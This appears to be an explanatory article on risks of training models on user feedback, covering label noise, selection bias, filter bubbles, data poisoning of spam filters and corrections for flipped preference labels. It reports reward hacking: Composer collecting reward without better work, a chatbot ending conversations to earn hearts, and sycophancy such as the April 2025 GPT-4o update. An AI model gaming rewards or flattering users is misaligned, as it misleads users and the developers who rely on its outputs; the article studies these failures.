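# Risks of learning from user data: noisy labels, filter bubbles and poisoning by users

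## How deployed systems learn from their users

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after their release. A spam filter learns from the messages that people report as junk, a video site's recommender learns from what people watch, and a chatbot's developer may train its next model on conversations with the current one. This data is called user feedback, and it includes anything users say or do that a developer turns into a training signal, such as ratings, clicks, replies, edits and follow-up messages. It is plentiful and inexpensive, but most of the people who produce it aren't trying to train a system, and a few may want the system to learn something harmful.

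Deployed systems learn from their users in a loop of four steps. The system chooses what to show or ask a user. The user responds. Software converts the response into a label (the answer the model should have given) or a reward (a number for how good the output was). The developer then updates the model and releases the new version, which chooses what to show or ask next.

Each turn of the loop leaves a record (x, y, f, p), where x is the input, y is the system's output, f is the user's feedback and p is the propensity, the probability that this example entered the training data. For a spam filter, x is an email, y is the filter's verdict that the email is legitimate, and f is the user's click on "report junk". The propensity is easier to overlook because nothing on the screen corresponds to it. Most people seldom open their junk folder, so a legitimate message that the filter wrongly blocks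 has a much smaller p than a junk message that it wrongly lets through. The filter therefore gets much less feedback about the legitimate messages it blocks than about the junk it lets through. In general, p is the probability that the system showed the example multiplied by the probability that the user then reacted to it. Developers can log the first probability because their own software sets it, but they have to estimate the second.

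Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up or a junk report. Implicit feedback is inferred from behaviour, such as a click or a rephrased request. Implicit feedback is far more abundant, because users produce it by using the product, but somebody has to decide what it means. A person who rephrases a question may have disliked the answer or just thought of a better question.

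### Choosing examples and updating the model

Most products choose outputs to be useful and collect feedback as a by-product. In active learning, feedback is the main aim, and the system chooses which examples to have labelled, usually those with the least certain predictions. The formula for choosing them is called the selection rule, or the acquisition function in papers. The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling. Suppose a filter gives three unlabelled emails probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.03 of being spam. Uncertainty sampling sends the second to a person, because the other two predictions are already near 0 or 1 and labelling those emails would probably change the filter little. With more than two categories, one common version picks the input whose most probable answer has the lowest probability under the model. The method can save a lot of labelling, but the labelled examples are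 no longer a representative sample of the email that arrives.

Active learning belongs to the first step of the loop, while periodic retraining and online learning belong to the last. In periodic retraining, a developer gathers records for weeks or months, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. In online learning, the model updates as records arrive, one at a time or in small batches, and the updated model serves the next users. Online learning keeps up with new kinds of spam or new slang, but it leaves less time to notice a bad batch of data.

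Unlike the other categories, preference tuning is defined by how the feedback is used rather than by the training schedule. It trains a language model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. A developer may first train a second model to predict people's ratings, then use the predictions as rewards. Other methods adjust the language model directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one not. The ratings may come from paid labellers or from users, and the tuning can happen once before release or repeatedly afterwards.

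### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of a fast loop. The simplest case it describes is Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. "RL" is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries out actions and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

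Their illustration of how a keystroke becomes a reward is worth following. Say that the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is a, then showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a), which simplifies to a − 0.25. This is positive exactly when a is above 0.25. A model that maximises the reward will thus stay silent when acceptance is unlikely, although nobody has told it the threshold. (The reward in actual use is more complicated, and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.)

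The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same volume of requests, users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit to them was fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent model that reads and edits files, runs commands and carries out whole programming tasks. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulation. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, and that a model standing in for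 the user introduces errors of its own. Cursor therefore added a stage that trains the model on interactions with real users. Daily Dose of DS, a publisher of machine-learning courses, dates the account of this stage to March 2026.

Each cycle starts with the deployed version of Composer. Software in the editor records billions of tokens (the fragments of words and code that language models process) from users' interactions with it, and Cursor turns these interactions into rewards. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* lists codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets as data the company may log from users who have switched off "Privacy Mode", and rules out training on the data of those who have switched it on. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the full reward. Part of it is based on Composer's edits, and the measures they report suggest that they are interested in whether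 users keep those edits and whether they complain afterwards.

Cursor uses the rewards to calculate an adjustment to all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It tests the adjusted model and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in one day.

The reason for the hurry is mathematical. Methods of this family, called policy gradient methods, estimate which way to change the model from the formula

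gradient = average of [ r · ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where r is the reward computed from the feedback f, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that increases what follows it. In words, each update pushes up the probability of an output in proportion to the reward it earned, or down if the reward was negative. But the average has to run over outputs from the very model that is under training. Data of this kind is "on-policy". After an update, the old records describe a model that no longer exists. Suppose that Composer used to answer a certain request by rewriting the whole file, that users disliked this, and that an update made rewriting rare. The old records remain full of rewrites and contain very little about what the new version does in their place. There are corrections for stale data, but Jackson and colleagues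 say that training on it would add difficulty and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data they find the signal noisy, and they need large batches to see any progress.

A five-hour cycle also depends on users responding quickly. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to eventually work in the background for hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work. The data would presumably also be harder to keep on-policy, because a newer version may be deployed by the time the feedback arrives.

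Before releasing an updated model, Cursor checks whether it does anything worse than the previous version. One of the test suites, CursorBench, takes its tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. These tasks are large and vaguely worded. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median of 181 changed lines of code per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and a median description length of 390 characters. The report also describes narrower tests, such as whether the model avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question. These tests are useful because their content does not come from the same stream of feedback as the training signal. However, Cursor's engineers are not typical of its customers, so the tests could miss a fault that appears only in other people's work.

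Cursor then measured the effect on users with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users over the same period and compare the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If persistence and complaints resemble the signals in the reward, an improvement in them shows that the training optimised those signals, but is weaker evidence that the code got better. Composer did learn to collect reward without doing better work, for instance by asking a question when it might otherwise have made a bad edit.

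All of this describes Cursor's practice in early 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Which chatbot companies train on conversations, and why

Cursor updates its model unusually quickly. Most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months, Jackson and colleagues wrote in their account of Tab. But training on customers' data is common. OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, this default applies to personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, where users can change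 a setting to opt out. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business, enterprise and education products or its API unless the customer opts in.

Anthropic trains models on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) if the user has allowed it or has explicitly opted in some other way, for example by joining a testing programme, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. Switching the setting off keeps new chats out of future training, but does not remove data from models already trained or training runs already begun, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini also trains on user conversations. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher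 at Stanford, told the broadcaster that outsiders do not really know what the companies remove from the data or how they clean it.

These terms establish little more than permission to train on conversations. Such training can mean having a model imitate the text or treating the user's reactions as rewards, as Cursor does, and the two methods carry somewhat different risks.

OpenAI says that the content users share makes its models more accurate and better at users' specific problems, and improves their general capabilities and safety. Users also produce more data than paid labellers can, and they bring real, badly specified problems rather than tasks invented for labelling. Real use also varies between organisations. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations whose code is unusual, and the records of an organisation's own programmers are the natural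 training material for these.

### Where the loop goes wrong

Five kinds of problem can arise at different points. Wrong labels arise between the second and third steps, when f differs from the correct answer. For example, someone presses Tab by accident or marks as junk a newsletter they once subscribed to. Random errors tend to cancel out over many records, but errors that thousands of people make in the same direction do not, and more data only makes the model more confident in them.

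A proxy is a measurable signal used in place of what the developer wants. A wrong proxy is a fault in the third step, even when every record is accurate. The log correctly records that the user kept Composer's edit, but the developer wanted correct code, and people also keep edits with bugs they have not found.

Selection bias concerns the propensity p. It is the error that arises because examples with feedback differ from those without it, and it comes from both the system's choices in the first step and users' habits in the second. When Tab shows no suggestion, users have nothing to accept or reject. When a chatbot company excludes its business customers by default, their propensity is close to zero, even if their work differs greatly from that of consumers.

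The fourth step leads back to the first, creating a feedback loop in which a model's outputs shape the training data for its next version. Suppose Tab's early suggestions in a rare programming language are poor. Users reject them, the model learns to make fewer suggestions in that language, and the next version has few new records to learn from. In a recommender, the same mechanism could produce a filter bubble, where a person sees a narrower range of content because the system learns from their earlier behaviour.

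Data poisoning, finally, is the deliberate supply of training data to change what a model learns. It usually enters at the second step, through people posing as ordinary users, but active learning also exposes the first step, because an attacker can craft examples that the selection rule will pick. An early target was the "naive Bayes" spam filter, which compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes how an attacker can send harmless-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter labels these messages as spam and updates itself online, so it begins to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam and becomes less reliable on legitimate mail. The attacker needs some idea of which words ordinary email contains, but doesn't need access to the filter's code.

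## Wrong labels in user feedback and how to train on them

Label noise occurs when recorded labels differ from the correct ones. The damage depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. In fixed-rate noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped, as when people occasionally hit the wrong button. In class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the correct label. For example, many dissatisfied users may click thumbs-up out of politeness, while satisfied users rarely click thumbs-down. In example-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the specific example. A fluent answer with a subtle error will probably get more undeserved approval than one with an obvious error.

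Let a be the share of users whom a response truly satisfies. Let ρ₊ be the share of satisfied users whose ratings come out as disapproval, and ρ₋ the share of dissatisfied users whose ratings come out as approval. Then

observed approval = a(1 − ρ₊) + (1 − a)ρ₋.

Suppose two responses have true approval rates of 70% and 60%. If 20% of all ratings flip at random, the better response scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the worse one scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The better response still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so telling the responses apart takes about three times as many.

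Now suppose that users rate the better response accurately, but 30% of those dissatisfied with the worse response approve it anyway. The worse response then has an approval rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%, which is higher than the better response's. Collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more likely. The worse response comes out ahead about 62% of the time with 100 ratings of each response, 84% with 1,000, and 99.9% with 10,000.

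The table also includes a case of class-dependent noise, in which dissatisfied users are equally polite about both responses. The last column gives the number of ratings per response that a standard test at the 5% significance level needs for an 80% chance of detecting the true order.

| Noise | Better response | Worse response | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | about 350 |
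| Fixed-rate: 20% of all ratings flip | 62% | 56% | about 1,050 |
| Class-dependent: 30% of dissatisfied users approve either response | 79% | 72% | about 590 |
| Example-dependent: 30% of dissatisfied users approve the worse response only | 70% | 72% | no number is enough |

Noise that preserves the order can still do harm. According to *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), even mild fixed-rate noise can make simple models, typically linear ones, perform close to random guessing. Class-dependent noise also shifts a classifier's decision threshold. Suppose users report only 60% of spam and never report legitimate mail, and the software labels all unreported mail as legitimate. A message with a true spam probability q then has a 0.6q probability of being labeled spam. A filter that blocks messages more likely than not to be labeled spam will block only those with q above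 0.83.

### Feedback in chat logs

Chat logs contain a lot of feedback, but someone has to find it before a model can train on it, and this step adds its own errors. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to GPT models.

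Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of criticism: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, though praise was rare.

Two of the researchers labelled the same set of about 54 conversations. Their agreement was substantial, but they labelled some messages differently even though they had written guidelines and could see the whole conversation. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, criticism or neither, and 0.60 on all six categories.

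Automatic detection was much worse. Liu and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions and worked examples. It chose correctly between praise, criticism and neither for 55% of messages, and among the six categories for 49%. Human readers had given the same label to only 30% of the messages it marked as criticism and 26% of those it marked as praise. Its accuracy in judging whether a message contained any feedback was 42%, and it found 36% of the feedback. (The 42% must have been counted differently from the 55%, because merging praise and criticism into one category can only remove errors.) Current models would probably do better, but the rest of the study relied on GPT-4o-mini's labels.

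The study also found that, in both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tend to praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised a chatbot to encourage it after getting around its safeguards. Such praise may be sincere, in which case the label is correct but praise is the wrong proxy for a good response. Many of the messages in the "praise" group were probably not praise, however, given the detector's record.

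Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method, KTO, made praised replies more likely and criticised replies less likely. In the other methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies for the small models to imitate. It answered either random requests or requests whose original reply had drawn criticism, and in one version it also saw the criticism. The researchers tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten two-turn questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer, harder and taken from real use. These are the scores with WildChat as the training data:

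| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies where the old one drew criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

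Using the content of the criticism gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but significantly worse scores on WildBench than imitating replies to random requests. Training on LMSYS gave the same result on WildBench, while on MT-Bench Vicuna improved and Mistral got slightly worse. Most of Mistral's large gains came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training on criticism may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request closely. The detector's errors are another possible cause, since many of the replies it marked as criticised may not have been.

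### Why uncertain examples attract wrong labels

Active learning can raise the share of wrong labels even if people label just as carefully as before. Some of the examples that uncertainty sampling picks lie near the boundary between two categories because they are ambiguous. *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten four that looks like a nine. Labeling such an image might help the model place the boundary, or the image might be one that no classifier could reliably get right, and the model's uncertainty can be the same in both cases.

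People find many of the same examples hard. Suppose they mislabel 5% of clear emails and 30% of borderline ones, and that 10% of all emails are borderline. In a random sample, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% of the labels will be wrong, compared with 30% in a sample of only borderline emails.

How much this matters is less clear. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated the effect with a simple classifier and three public datasets, on breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. The classifier started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more, five at a time. When all labels were correct, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) over the whole run. Uy then made hard examples more likely to be mislabelled and compared the results with fixed-rate noise at the same average error rate.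 On the tumour data, the advantage of uncertainty sampling was 0.8 to 1.3 points smaller than under fixed-rate noise, at average error rates from 2.5% to 20%. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference. Even with 30% noise, uncertainty sampling stayed ahead of random sampling on average.

Uy also tested whether errors near the boundary do more damage than errors elsewhere. In another set of runs, uncertainty sampling collected about as many wrong labels, but the errors fell at random. This did not reliably improve results on any dataset, which suggests that developers should worry mainly about how many wrong labels the selection rule collects. However, Uy kept every example's chance of a wrong label below 45%. The noise can be worse in practice, because most people may mislabel a sufficiently misleading example.

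### Asking several people

The oldest remedy is to collect several labels for the same example. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 90% of the time and a vote of five is right 94% of the time. But voting amplifies shared mistakes. If an example is so misleading that each rater has only a 40% chance of labeling it correctly, the chance that a majority vote of five is correct falls to 32%.

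A majority vote also gives careless and careful raters equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the correct labels and each rater's reliability together. Every rater has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each label they might give for each possible correct answer. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the correct labels, for instance by majority vote.
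2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses and fill in that rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer k for every example. It is proportional to πₖ, the overall frequency of answer k, multiplied by the probability, from each rater's matrix, of the label that this rater gave if k is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and good and bad answers are equally common. The most reliable rater labels an answer "good" and the other two label it "bad". The score for "good" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the score for "bad" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the answer is good is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though the majority labeled it "bad".

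The method assumes that raters make errors independently of each other, given the correct answer. If two raters tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look reliable and makes a third rater who is right look unreliable. Labels from another source can help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to labels from two language models and took its starting estimates from 400 examples labelled by people. This is one use of a trusted set, which is a set of examples labelled under controlled conditions and kept separate from user data.

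Recent work applies the idea to preference tuning. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a confusion matrix for each person who compares responses. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a single reliability score per person during training and gives less weight to people with low scores. On MultiPref, a dataset with many annotators, it found a group of unreliable ones even when it started by assuming that people are right 99% of the time. But *RE-PO* bases reliability on how well a person's choices match the preferences the model is learning, so a careful person with unusual tastes could also get a low score. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) makes the more general objection that some disagreement reflects plausible differences between people. A method that assumes one correct answer will treat these differences as mistakes.

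A chatbot response is usually rated, if at all, only by the person it was written for. Developers who can afford only one label per item can still choose who gives it. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, studied technicians who sort warranty claims for a manufacturer. Their method assumes that the chance of a wrong label rises with the model's uncertainty and falls with the labeller's accuracy, and it assigns claims to technicians to minimise the worst expected error. In most of their tests, it matched or nearly matched the best existing methods. It requires past data on each labeller's accuracy and control over who labels what, which a company has with its own technicians but seldom with its customers.

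### Correcting the loss

Another remedy leaves the labels alone and changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a correction for class-dependent noise. Let L₊ be the ordinary loss of a prediction if the label is positive, and L₋ its loss if the label is negative. With ρ₊ and ρ₋ as the shares of truly positive and truly negative examples that get the wrong label, the corrected losses are

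for a recorded positive: [(1 − ρ₋)L₊ − ρ₊L₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

for a recorded negative: [(1 − ρ₊)L₋ − ρ₋L₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Suppose the correct label is positive, and positive and negative labels each have a 20% chance of being flipped. The loss is L₊ = 0.2 if computed with a positive label and L₋ = 1.6 with a negative one. Without a correction, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.48, which overstates the error of a good prediction. The corrected loss is −0.27 if the recorded label is positive and 2.07 if it is negative. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.27) + 0.2 × 2.07, which equals L₊ = 0.2 before rounding.

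This correction makes the losses vary more, so training needs more data. The variation grows as ρ₊ + ρ₋ approaches 1, and at 1 the labels contain no information. Still, on a synthetic dataset with 40% wrong labels, Natarajan and colleagues classified over 88% of examples correctly. They also proved that a simpler remedy, weighting the two kinds of label differently, works. For the spam filter with 40% of junk unreported, the right weights are 0.7 for mail recorded as spam and 0.3 for mail recorded as legitimate, which move the filter's threshold back from 0.83 to 0.5.

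The formula assumes known flip rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck in practice and proposes a method that works without the rates. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by testing different values on held-out data, and later researchers estimated them from the noisy labels.

The assumption that examples of the same class share one flip rate is harder to fix. In the earlier example, the worse response had a 72% approval rate and the better one had 70%. A developer who assumes a fixed 20% noise rate will estimate the true approval rates as (0.72 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 87% and (0.70 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 83%. This correction widens the worse response's false lead from two points to more than three.

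### Finding the wrong labels

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, looks for labels that are probably wrong. The developer splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no label is checked with a model trained on it. The developer then calculates a threshold for each class. For spam, this is the average predicted spam probability among emails labelled spam, say 0.8. An email labelled legitimate with a predicted spam probability of 0.9 is above that threshold, so it counts as likely spam with a wrong label. Counting such cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of the flip rates. The developer can remove the suspicious examples or have a person check them, and then retrain.

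The thresholds partly correct for models that are overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. But the method assumes class-dependent noise and reasonably accurate predictions. It works best on isolated mistakes, such as one mislabelled email among hundreds of similar, correctly labelled ones. If most users report a legitimate newsletter as junk, every model in the procedure will learn to classify it as junk, and the method will flag the few correct labels as likely errors.

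Human review does not always determine the correct label for a suspicious example either. Towards Data Science, an online publication, reports that several labellers could not agree on around a hundred examples in Northcutt's 2021 analysis of popular test sets.

### Preference tuning with flipped preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way to tune a model on pairs of responses, calculates a margin for each pair:

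m = β [ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ].

Here y₁ is the response recorded as preferred, y₂ is the other, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before the tuning, and β is a constant. DPO treats σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) as the probability that a person prefers y₁, and its loss is −log σ(m). The size of the adjustment for each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(m), so the pairs that most contradict the model have the most influence. These include pairs with flipped labels, once the model has learned to favour the better response.

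The first corrections assumed that every pair has the same chance ε of a flip. Write L for the loss on the recorded pair and L′ for the loss with the two responses swapped. "Conservative DPO" (cDPO), from 2023, uses the mixture (1 − ε)L + εL′. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that this is still a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. They carried over the 2013 correction to get "robust DPO" (rDPO), with the loss

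[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Their bound on the trained model's error grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To keep the bound constant with 20% flips, a developer needs 2.8 times as many pairs, about the same factor as in the example with the 62% and 56% approval rates. With 40% flips, the 2.8 rises to 25. The theory assumes that ε is known, but in practice the developer has to tune it.

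These corrections can fail when the chance of a flip depends on the example. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, choosing the pairs by features of the responses. They measured how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test pairs correctly. With 40% of the labels flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, accuracy was 52% with DPO, 54% with cDPO and 48% with rDPO, compared with 50% for random guessing.

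Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, reached 71%. It estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features that may make a comparison difficult, such as the lengths of the responses, and reverses the training signal if the estimate is above one half. Its guarantee holds only if the flip probabilities are accurate. In the experiment, the researchers generated the flips with a formula of the same general type as FA-DPO's, although they made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Real errors may not follow such a formula, and one rating per response may not be enough to detect this. For example, a 72% approval rate is equally consistent with a good response and an overrated one.

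Two methods from 2026 use the model's own margins to judge whether a label is right. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO. It then scores each pair as clean, flipped or tied, depending on whether the margin agrees with the label, contradicts it or is close to average. Its loss combines three objectives in proportion to these scores: following the label, reversing it and keeping the margin small. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's responses beat ordinary DPO's in an average of 60.5% of comparisons, against 55.5% for the next-best method. It lost to DPO in a few combinations.

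*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as recorded; at ½, it ignores the pair; and at 0, it reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the margin clearly contradicts the label. Luo and colleagues tested this method, RW-DPO, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, after flipping some of the labels at random. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 prompts on which a judge model preferred the resulting model's response to that of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, counting ties as half.

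| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two newer methods still perform well with flipped pairs in the data, but apparently not because they identify those pairs. Flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of PLC-DPO's corrections. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat DPO by a similar amount when no flips were added. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reducing the influence of pairs that contradict the model, or from coping with errors already in UltraFeedback.

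Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can detect. A developer might know exactly what share of people prefer each response in a pair, have one recorded choice, and consider a flip as likely as not. The best possible guess about whether the label flipped would then have an error rate equal to the share of people who honestly prefer the less popular response. For a pair that divides people 70 to 30, the guess is wrong 30% of the time, because a surprising choice may come from the honest minority. Their condition for recovering every flip among 20,000 pairs requires that only about one person in 20,000 would honestly choose the less popular response in each pair. Asking a second person about the same pair adds information that changing the loss cannot.

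Label flips that follow a pattern remain the hardest case. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depend on several features, and tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned and true directions of preference, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%. The angle was 0.591 with DPO and 0.566 with RW-DPO, the best of the methods they compared, which did not include FA-DPO. Training on the correct labels reduced it to 0.153.

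## When users reward the wrong behaviour

Correcting label noise recovers, at best, what users really thought of a response, which can still be the wrong thing to train on. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, the chatbot praises the plan, and the delighted user clicks thumbs-up. The click is sincere, but the developer wanted a sound assessment and was using approval as a proxy for one. Approval is a good proxy when users can tell whether a response did its job, as with code that crashes, but a poor one when they can't see the fault or when they enjoy it, as with undeserved praise.

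### How an approval reward can change the best response

Developers usually combine several rewards in a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and train the model to make responses with a high total more likely. Suppose the original reward is 0.80 for a candid reply about the business plan and 0.70 for a flattering one. The developer is considering two possible additions, each with a weight of 0.3. One is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, which is 50% for the candid reply and 75% for the flattering one. The other is the predicted chance that the user returns the next day, which is 40% for the candid reply and 60% for the flattering one.

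| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Original + approval | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Original + return | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Original + approval + return | 1.07 | 1.105 |

Each addition looks safe on its own because the candid reply still scores higher. With both, the flattering reply scores higher and training begins to favour flattery. A single addition can also reverse the order if its weight is large enough. The approval reward alone does so at any weight above 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4.

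Average test scores can hide the cases where user approval rewards the wrong behaviour. On most requests, users probably dislike the same things as the developer, such as wrong formulas and missed instructions, so training on their approval improves the typical response. It does harm only on requests where people like an answer that is inaccurate or bad for them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the weight of a reward based on the hearts that users can attach to messages in Meta's chatbot. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages. Hearts seemed a sensible choice because a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average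 score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each objective counted in training, and scores for a single response were not added together. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

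| Weight on hearts | Heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Most of the visible change was a more cheerful tone, but the chatbot also began to end conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated farewells. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

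The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this because it came from models that nobody had trained directly on hearts. In those models' conversations, "bye" usually marked a pleasant ending, but it stopped doing so once training rewarded the word itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

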